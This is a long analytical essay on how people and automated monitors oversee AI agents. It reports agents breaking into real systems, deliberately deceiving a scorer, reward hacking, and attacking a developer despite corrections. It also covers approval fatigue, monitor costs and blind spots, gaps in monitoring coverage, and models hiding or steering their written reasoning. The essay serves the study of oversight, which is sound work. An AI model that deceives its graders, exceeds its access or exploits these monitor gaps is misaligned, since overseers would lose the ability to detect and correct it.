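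METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis often unreliable. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of it. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. The conclusions about motives therefore rest on a light check of a very large record, and someone who read more of the record might revise them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in the company's search for cases in which its own models had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

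### Task, confusion or strategy?

The simplest explanation for these incidents is that the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks and would not give up. The pattern at OpenAI fits this well. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents trying mainly to escape oversight would have had little reason to wait for an impossible task.

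The assigned task was to use one particular weakness, and the instructions ruled out other routes. The agents went on pursuing a passing score, which makes this reward hacking on a very large scale. Reward hacking doesn't fully describe their behavior, though, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it suspects that the habit carried over to channels it had never approved.

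Confusion about the setting explains more of what happened at Anthropic. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that attacks a real company under those conditions may be reckless, but it has also been misinformed.

The explanation is weaker for the attack on the developer in UK AISI's test. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the developer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Simple confusion should sometimes have led to the opposite mistake, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model arrives at whatever belief lets it carry on. A less damning reading is that Mythos 5, which really was in an evaluation, may just have overestimated how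 much of its surroundings was part of the evaluation. But that does not easily explain the samples in which the model attacked despite 16 corrections.

Confusion about the task explains very little of what the agents did in the Hugging Face case. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task, and many agents acknowledged that it was not. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

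The agents clearly set out to deceive the scorer, and they planned it openly in their reasoning. If they had also planned to deceive people, we would expect to find more traces of that in their reasoning. The lack of such traces is evidence against a hidden strategic plan but doesn't rule one out, because UK AISI found that models often cheat without writing about it, and METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for the traces.

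OpenAI also found that models can become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. This change should have less effect on a model with a settled plan to evade oversight. But the customer version might make a model expect closer supervision, in which case a model with such a plan would also behave better.

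These explanations call for different remedies. If agents cheat because they persist too long, a developer can remove impossible tasks and reward agents for admitting they cannot finish. If they are misinformed, they need accurate instructions, and if they are strategic, they need checks they cannot predict. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate the motives behind their most serious incidents, and that it had documented dozens of others before the Hugging Face incident.

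Investigations after the fact, however, give limited evidence of whether an agent cheats out of trained habit or because it has weighed its chances of being caught. A direct test would give groups of identical agents the same tempting task and truthfully tell each group that people will review 1%, 10% or 50% of runs. Agents acting on habit should cheat about equally often in each group, while agents weighing their chances should cheat less as the review rate rises. METR could not run such a test on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

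## How well do people check when there is too much to review?

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped by default to ask its user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Because a person had to approve each of these actions, p was 1, and effective coverage depended entirely on d, the chance that the person recognises a harmful request. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading has a d of zero but leaves the same record of approvals as a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking so often that they stop paying attention.

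### What 1,053 testers approved

The largest measurement of d for permission requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

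The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The rest of the table can be calculated from how often the two disagreed, which the company reports.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
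| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, which raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point over the check alone. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of them.

Testers did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain that drop, but not why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands at the start. Some of the drop may also be a selection effect, since people who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

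The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no database of their own to lose and may have approved commands that would have alarmed them at work. Knowing they were being evaluated, however, should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the article announcing that it would become the default. The 89% comes without a matching false-positive rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

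In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own agents, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The engineers wrote that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The later study suggests that such people are rare. Developers working on their own code would still miss most dangerous commands even if they caught three times as many as the testers did.

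A detection rate of 13.6% still has some value. It is more than four times the coding company's 3% effective coverage, and because a permission request comes before the action, a refusal prevents the harm. An agent that tried fifty clearly dangerous commands would almost certainly be refused at least once, but a single command that deletes a database would get through about six times in seven.

### What users do on their own projects

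Anthropic's usage data come from people with real work at stake, and these users approve 97% of permission requests. About 62% have at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Users who have disabled requests in either way aren't even asked to review every action.

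Evidence from outside the company is consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of permission requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the files. Because the study analyses only reports of trouble, it can't show how often the same habits cause no problems.

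Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

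### Why people miss what is in front of them

Psychologists have studied lapses like these since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025).

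People's accuracy can start to decline within minutes. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had 595 students watch characters flash past for nine minutes and press a key whenever they saw a zero. In the ten-second pauses between the task's five blocks, about half the students saw how accurate they had been. Without this feedback, the share of zeros students caught fell by about 3 percentage points per block, or 13 points over the task. With it, the share fell by less than 1 point per block.

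Both groups had the same rest, so the feedback made the difference. People who approve an agent's requests get almost no feedback, because a harmful command they let through may not cause visible trouble until much later. Telling them to be careful is a poor substitute. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that Mackworth could reduce the decline with a break, a telephone call or feedback, but not by urging people to be especially attentive.

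People also miss more when there is little to find, even when they are not tired. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

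Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers, but experiments that change only the number of targets find the same effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. This effect may be why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start, since nearly every request they had seen was harmless. In the earlier example of the coding company's monitor, one action in 100,000 is harmful, so the reviewers face targets a thousand times rarer than the radiologists did.

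A third problem is that the reviewer starts with a recommendation, because the agent has already proposed the action. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy still fell from 82.3% with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

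Relying on automation can improve people's performance. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Following a good adviser helps a reviewer in most cases, but it is dangerous when the adviser is wrong, and an overseer is there to find those cases.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

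Rest and feedback can restore attention within a day, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is also slower damage: "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practices, and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. A developer who no longer writes code gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The paper argues that current products make this worse because one person has to use the agent for their own work and supervise it at the same time.

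The best numbers for skill loss come from medicine. Sánchez's position paper cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Nobody has yet shown a drop of that size in people who oversee coding agents.

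Training can make the problem worse, because developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. Tired users are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on approvals can reward such summaries, which make it easier for users not to look closely. This is reward hacking, because approval becomes a less reliable measure of quality as the user's attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't document a product in which it has occurred. A developer could look for it by comparing approvals with an independent judgement of the same work.

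They propose many remedies, including having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, look at related actions in one batch, take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. Most of these take reviewer time. If the coding company's reviewers spent one of their six daily hours on breaks and unaided practice, their total review time would fall from 3,600 minutes to 3,000, and d would have to rise from 0.5 to above 0.6 for effective coverage to improve.

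Another of their proposals is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets also help people find the real ones. Their volunteers searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays, and missed fewer of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one. But when there were two kinds of target, volunteers improved mostly at finding the kind that the researchers had planted more often. If a company plants only file deletions, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting deletions but not leaks.

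Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to follow and authorise as they happen. Some users do seem to cope. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that the developers planned the work, supervised actively and gave agents only a few tasks at a time, though they did not always read the code. Those habits limit how much work an agent can do, and agents did less work unaided in 2025 than they do now.

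### Following an agent's work in a biology laboratory

Passi, who wrote that position paper with two others, also studied oversight at first hand in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The research organisation Data & Society published Passi and Singh's report on this fieldwork, *The Oversight Fallacy*, in July 2026. The report divides oversight in the laboratory into auditing after the work is done, monitoring during it, and steering before it starts.

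In the auditing case, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's averages fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. The team found only by reviewing its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to match the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a wrong answer on another set of flies.

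Reading the steps takes time, however. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from east to west. The answer is two words long, but the messages total 7,230 words and take about half an hour to read.

Monitoring can take much less effort if the overseer knows what to look at. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the two front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. A glance at the plot could show whether the analysis had gone badly wrong, so d was high for that kind of error. But if the agent moved data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, every label could shift by a single video frame and the plot would still look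 right, so d would be near zero for that error.

Steering the agent with a detailed prompt moves the effort to the start, because someone has to write the prompt. It rules out some mistakes, but the scientists worried that it might also reveal the solution they were testing the agent on. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt but cost less to run.

Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs to know the system's limits, see what it is doing, control it and step in on time. Builders tend to give users a way to step in, such as a pause button, without the information they need to decide when to use it. Passi and Singh want builders to link each part of an output to the steps that produced it, and employers to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the work. The fieldwork explains how errors get past overseers, but it does not measure how often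 this happens.

Better displays may not make people's checks more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how people check an agent that browses the web. When people used it to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

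### Would people do better with fewer, weightier requests?

The failures above mostly involve long streams of small requests, so people might review well if agents asked them less often, and about things that matter. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving attention for decisions that need human judgement. Developers already work this way to some extent. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that they put most of their supervision into planning so that they have less to do later.

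Anthropic's data seem to support this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, among the approval designs it surveys, plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, and the single-line commands that dominate real products give the least.

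But a rejection rate is not a detection probability. If a share s of requests deserve rejection, and reviewers wrongly reject a share f of the rest, then

rejection rate = s × d + (1 − s) × f

Suppose users reject 5% of sound plans. They would then reject about 39% of all plans if 45% were faulty and they caught 80% of those, or if 75% were faulty and they caught only half. The 3% for commands is just as ambiguous, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design or have changed their minds. The 39% is good evidence that people read plans and push back, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

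Early in a session, when testers had seen few requests, they still approved about 83% of the planted dangerous commands. This suggests that asking for approval less often is not enough by itself. If plans do get better scrutiny, it is probably because they contain more information and users care how the work will turn out.

Even a careful review of a plan covers only what the agent intends to do. In the interviews behind *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), some developers treated the plan as a reliable substitute for the work and used it to read less code. But *Waypoint* (2026) points out that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses about the existing code, or where the agent is likely to go wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix something unrelated, and a plan for that repair might not have mentioned the deletion.

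Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment did not measure how well they do this. Researchers could measure it by planting a harmful step in plans that developers review for their own projects, varying how many plans each developer sees, and counting how many planted steps they catch.

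## Can automated monitors make continuous oversight affordable?

An automated monitor can read every action an agent takes without getting tired. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, the automated check stopped far more of the commands than the human testers did. Since a monitor can bring coverage close to 100%, the overseer needs to know how much computing power each check uses and how much of the harm it detects.

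### What each kind of monitor costs

The most thorough kind of monitor is a language model that reads the full record of the agent's work, including any reasoning the agent wrote down. A classifier is usually a smaller model trained to make one narrow decision, and it returns only a score. A probe uses a language model's activations instead of reading text. Activations are the thousands of internal numbers the model computes for each token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

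*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how little computing a probe needs. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, therefore performs about 8 billion operations per token. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version adds only about 377,000, because the model has already computed the activations the probe uses.

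By the same rule, the larger Gemma model itself uses 54 billion operations per token. Suppose the coding company's agent is a model of that size and uses $100 of computing a day, or 1 cent per action. The monitors would then cost roughly this much:

| Monitor | Share of the agent's computing | Cost per action | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model of the same size | 100% | 1 cent | $100 |
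| Classifier with 4 billion parameters | 15% | 0.15 cents | $15 |
| Probe | 0.0007% | under 0.00001 cents | under 1 cent |

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running a system. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models used for comparison.

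The figures in the table are for a monitor that reads each token once and writes almost nothing. A monitor costs more if it reasons at length before giving a verdict, or if it rereads everything whenever the agent acts. Over 100 equally long actions, a monitor that rereads everything would read 5,050 actions' worth of text instead of 100. Developers can avoid most of the cost of rereading by storing the monitor's earlier computations.

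Probes have a practical restriction too. They need the activations, which a company that rents its agent from a developer normally cannot see.

### How a cheap first stage pays for a strong second one

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) screened conversations for help with dangerous weapons. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the successor, considered both figures obstacles to wide use.

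Their solution was escalation, which means passing suspicious cases from a cheap check to an expensive one. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of cases, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what running the second classifier on everything would use. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that, so a more efficient second classifier would have saved little. The researchers then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic. That lowers the average to 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, which agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

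| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Strong classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Only part of this saving came from escalation, because a newer model and better engineering had already cut the strong classifier's computing to a third. The 3.5% is a share of the previous system's overhead, not of the guarded model's computing. If the previous system still added about 24% to the guarded model's computing, the new one would add less than 1%.

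The first stage can be oversensitive because a false positive there only triggers a second check. About 110 exchanges go to the second stage for every one that ends in a refusal. A miss at the first stage is more serious because no later stage checks that exchange. If the first-stage probe catches 90% of harmful exchanges and the second-stage classifier catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches 81%.

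The cheaper system did at least as well in tests. People trying to defeat it found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found about four. But if the new system were no better than the old one, there would still have been roughly a 12% chance of finding one weakness or none, so the result is stronger evidence that cutting the cost didn't weaken protection than that protection improved.

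Kramár and colleagues at Google arranged the two stages differently. Their probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and a language model decides the cases in between. When the language model judged about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone. They also found that a combination could beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars were wide.

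Both systems mainly defended against misuse by users. Anthropic's screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's for requests to assist cyberattacks. Google's probes processed only the user's request, so they could not detect a model doing something harmful after an innocent request. An agent's errors may also be harder to recognise than instructions for making a weapon, which are suspicious in almost any conversation. Whether a command to delete a database is harmful, for example, depends on whether it is the right database.

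Long records are another difficulty for probes that monitor agents, because an agent's records can run to millions of tokens. In Google's tests, the simplest probe, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A probe that looked for the most suspicious short stretch missed 9% in short prompts and 3% in very long ones.

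### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning. According to OpenAI, this covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the more serious cases reached people within 30 minutes. The company had found agents working around restrictions to finish a user's task, but no sabotage and no scheming, in which a system conceals its own aims.

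The 99.9% figure is coverage, p. Effective coverage is 0.999 × d, and the detection probability, d, could be anything from 0 to 1. If agents had committed 20 acts of sabotage and the monitor recognised 5% of such acts, OpenAI would still have had a 36% chance of finding none. With a detection probability of 90%, it would almost certainly have found some. Finding no sabotage is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the overseer knows d.

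OpenAI had some evidence about d, because the monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported. That suggests it is good at catching misbehaviour obvious enough for employees to notice. An overseer can also measure d on cases that people have found by hand, as UK AISI did, or on planted ones. A monitor that catches 100 out of 100 test cases probably has a d above 97%, but only for harms like those in the test.

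Coverage also depends on what the overseer counts. The missing 0.1% came mainly from unusual or local setups, so it was not a random sample of the work. A bigger gap was in runs that the coverage figure did not include. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. The runs behind the Hugging Face break-in were among those left out.

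Because the review came after each session, it could reveal a bad habit and limit further damage, but it could not prevent immediate, permanent harm.

A month later OpenAI described a check that runs before the action. Its coding agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited permissions, and a second agent approves or refuses any action that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. The coding agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and sent the other 720 to the reviewing agent, which refused seven. After those refusals, the coding agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At six minutes per request, people would need 72 hours to review all 720 requests, but only 18 minutes to handle the three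 that reached the user.

On artificial test cases, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions in which a coding agent went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewing agent does not guarantee security or protect against scheming. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, and a request with a harmful purpose can look harmless.

OpenAI built a whole-session monitor for its long-running model and tested it by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company does not explain why the earlier system caught the misbehaviour only after the fact, and that the model may have left its sandbox on occasions nobody knows about.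 The replay cannot rule out such escapes because it covered only known misbehaviour.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring and organized it into several stages. Classifiers that read activations now run on every token. They escalate flagged cases to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the full sequence of actions. The most serious alerts page staff. The company estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads.

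For the coding company, 20% would be $20 a day, which is trivial next to ten salaries. A 20% overhead matters more to a developer whose main expense is computing. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* expresses optimism about safe systems that are 10% less efficient than unsafe ones. This overhead is twice that, although computing for running models is only part of a developer's costs.

The new system is faster but not immediate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the work. The coding company's agent takes about 420 actions in an hour, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut work down automatically. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating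 dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the Institute has also started monitoring its evaluations as they run.

### Why a monitor may stay quiet about a possible bug

A more sensitive monitor misses less but raises more false alarms. OpenAI deliberately gave up some detection in its automated code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want each comment to have a high expected value, which they write as

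P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes a developer 6 minutes, and a false alarm also does 10 minutes' worth of damage to the developer's trust. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If developers are already fed up and each false alarm does 60 minutes' worth of damage, the threshold rises to 55%.

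Lost trust matters because a bug stays in the code if the developer ignores the reviewer's comment about it. In a hypothetical example, a noisy reviewer finds 80% of bugs, but developers act on only 30% of its correct comments, so 24% of bugs get fixed. A quieter reviewer finds only 60%, but developers act on 70% of its correct comments, so 42% get fixed. OpenAI tracks how developers respond to its reviewer, and they changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. They may have had good reasons to reject some of the others.

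The formula sets a much lower threshold for severe harms. If the error would waste 10,000 minutes, a warning is worth making at a probability of 0.16%, or about 600 false alarms for each real one. So a monitor that doesn't flag doubtful bugs should still flag a doubtful database deletion. Kramár and colleagues faced a similar choice with their probes, and weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate because real attacks are very rare.

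OpenAI makes its checks more sensitive during training, when no developer has to read the false alarms. Giving the reviewer more context can also make it more accurate. When it had access to the whole codebase and could run the program, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines, but this more thorough review takes longer.

### Monitors with the same blind spots as the agent

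OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent that writes much of the code. Whether this matters depends on why the agent made a mistake. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a restriction as an obstacle, but a copy that only judges the action has no task to finish. If the agent introduced a security hole because it failed to recognize that the code was unsafe, a copy will probably miss it too.

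Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this in OpenAI's data. When the model reviewed changes written entirely by AI, 46% of its comments led to a correction, compared with 53% for changes written by people. They conclude that oversight has not weakened much. The gap is small and could have other explanations, such as people taking less care with code they did not write.

In a second test, the researchers gave the reviewer different amounts of computing and measured how many known problems it found. Even with a small fraction of the computing the agent had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones. It consistently found fewer problems in AI-written code than in human-written code, and the number it found there fell more when it had less computing. An earlier AI reviewer had found the known problems and people had then confirmed them, so the test did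 not include any flaw that both reviewers miss.

An OpenAI researcher, responding to concerns about using the newest model to monitor itself, said that the company checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models. The research on correlated errors suggests that an older model may help less than one would expect from a separate model, because it may make some of the same mistakes as the newest one.

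Adding a probe to a classifier may work better than adding a second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores caught more than either did alone. They had trained both on similar data, so the difference probably comes from the probe reading activations instead of text. But a probe can't detect a harmful action if nothing in the supervised model's activations distinguishes it from a harmless one.

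### The people at the end of the chain

Automated review reduced OpenAI's 720 requests to three, but the amount of work agents do can grow by the same factor. If the coding company's agents took 10 million actions a day and the same share needed a person, reviewers would get 3,000 questions a day. At six minutes each, those questions would take 300 hours a day, or 50 reviewers.

Six minutes may also be optimistic, because the easy cases never reach a person. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing an AI's comments on her own code and realizing only after an hour of investigation that the AI was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to judge such comments also found it hard when the code was not theirs.

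A monitor may also lead people to check less. Trębacz said that developers at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer's approval. If they skip a check because the reviewer found no problems, the monitor has to catch everything they would have caught before it adds any protection. OpenAI has seen fewer accepted changes that later need a bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer has so far reduced ordinary bugs on balance.

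A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. These rules require little computing, and without them a better monitor would have made no difference that day.

### Will the evidence that monitors read still be there?

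Today's monitors are affordable partly because AI systems leave so much readable evidence. A monitor that reads "the tests are too hard, so I will copy the answer" in a system's reasoning can make a judgment in seconds, while one that sees only the finished code may have to work out where the answer came from.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the Institute's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, which examines four sources of evidence: a model's activations, written reasoning, actions and messages to other AI systems. Existing methods largely work well on today's models, but the report identifies more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. It concludes that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace the existing ones.

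According to Taylor, written reasoning is currently the most informative source for monitors. Developers could lose it by adopting models that reason through internal states instead of text, or by letting models store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read. They could still monitor actions alone, but Taylor describes this as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Simple probes are already in use, while more advanced ways of reading a model's internal states remain experimental.

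The experts interviewed for the report disagreed about how serious this is. Some doubted that designs with hidden reasoning will become dominant. Experts also disagreed about whether monitoring and blocking an AI's actions would be enough to prevent harm when its reasoning can't be read. The forecast assumes that nobody intervenes, but developers can choose to keep reasoning readable, which may reduce performance.

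By December the Institute had measurements from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". For example, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning cannot check steps the model does not write down.

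Models are also gaining some control over the reasoning they write down. In March, OpenAI found that reasoning models almost universally failed when asked to steer their written reasoning, according to The Decoder. In the Institute's later tests, recent models followed such instructions better, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests didn't measure how often models steer their reasoning unprompted, and the Institute still considers monitoring useful.

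### Do stronger models make better monitors?

Advances in AI make systems harder to understand, but they could also make monitors better at understanding them. In 2024, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. A later reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms. In OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

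Checking can also take less work than doing. An agent may have to search through many possibilities to write a correct change, while a reviewer needs to find only one way it fails. As long as this holds, an overseer can monitor the agent with an equally capable model and use much less computing than the agent does.

However, a more capable model isn't necessarily a better monitor. In Google's tests, which gave both models the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short harmful requests, while the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9%. Pro also raised fewer false alarms on innocent questions about security, so it may have been less inclined to flag requests in general rather than worse at recognizing harmful ones. Overall, Flash did about as well as Pro, and the best probes came close to both.

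Trębacz and colleagues expect the agent and the monitor to improve in parallel, and say there is no clean way to measure whether the monitor keeps its advantage. At OpenAI, the two are the same model. If the monitor needs more and more computing relative to the agent to find the same share of flaws, monitoring will become more expensive even as monitors improve.

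## Can debate and proofs make checking cheaper than doing the work?

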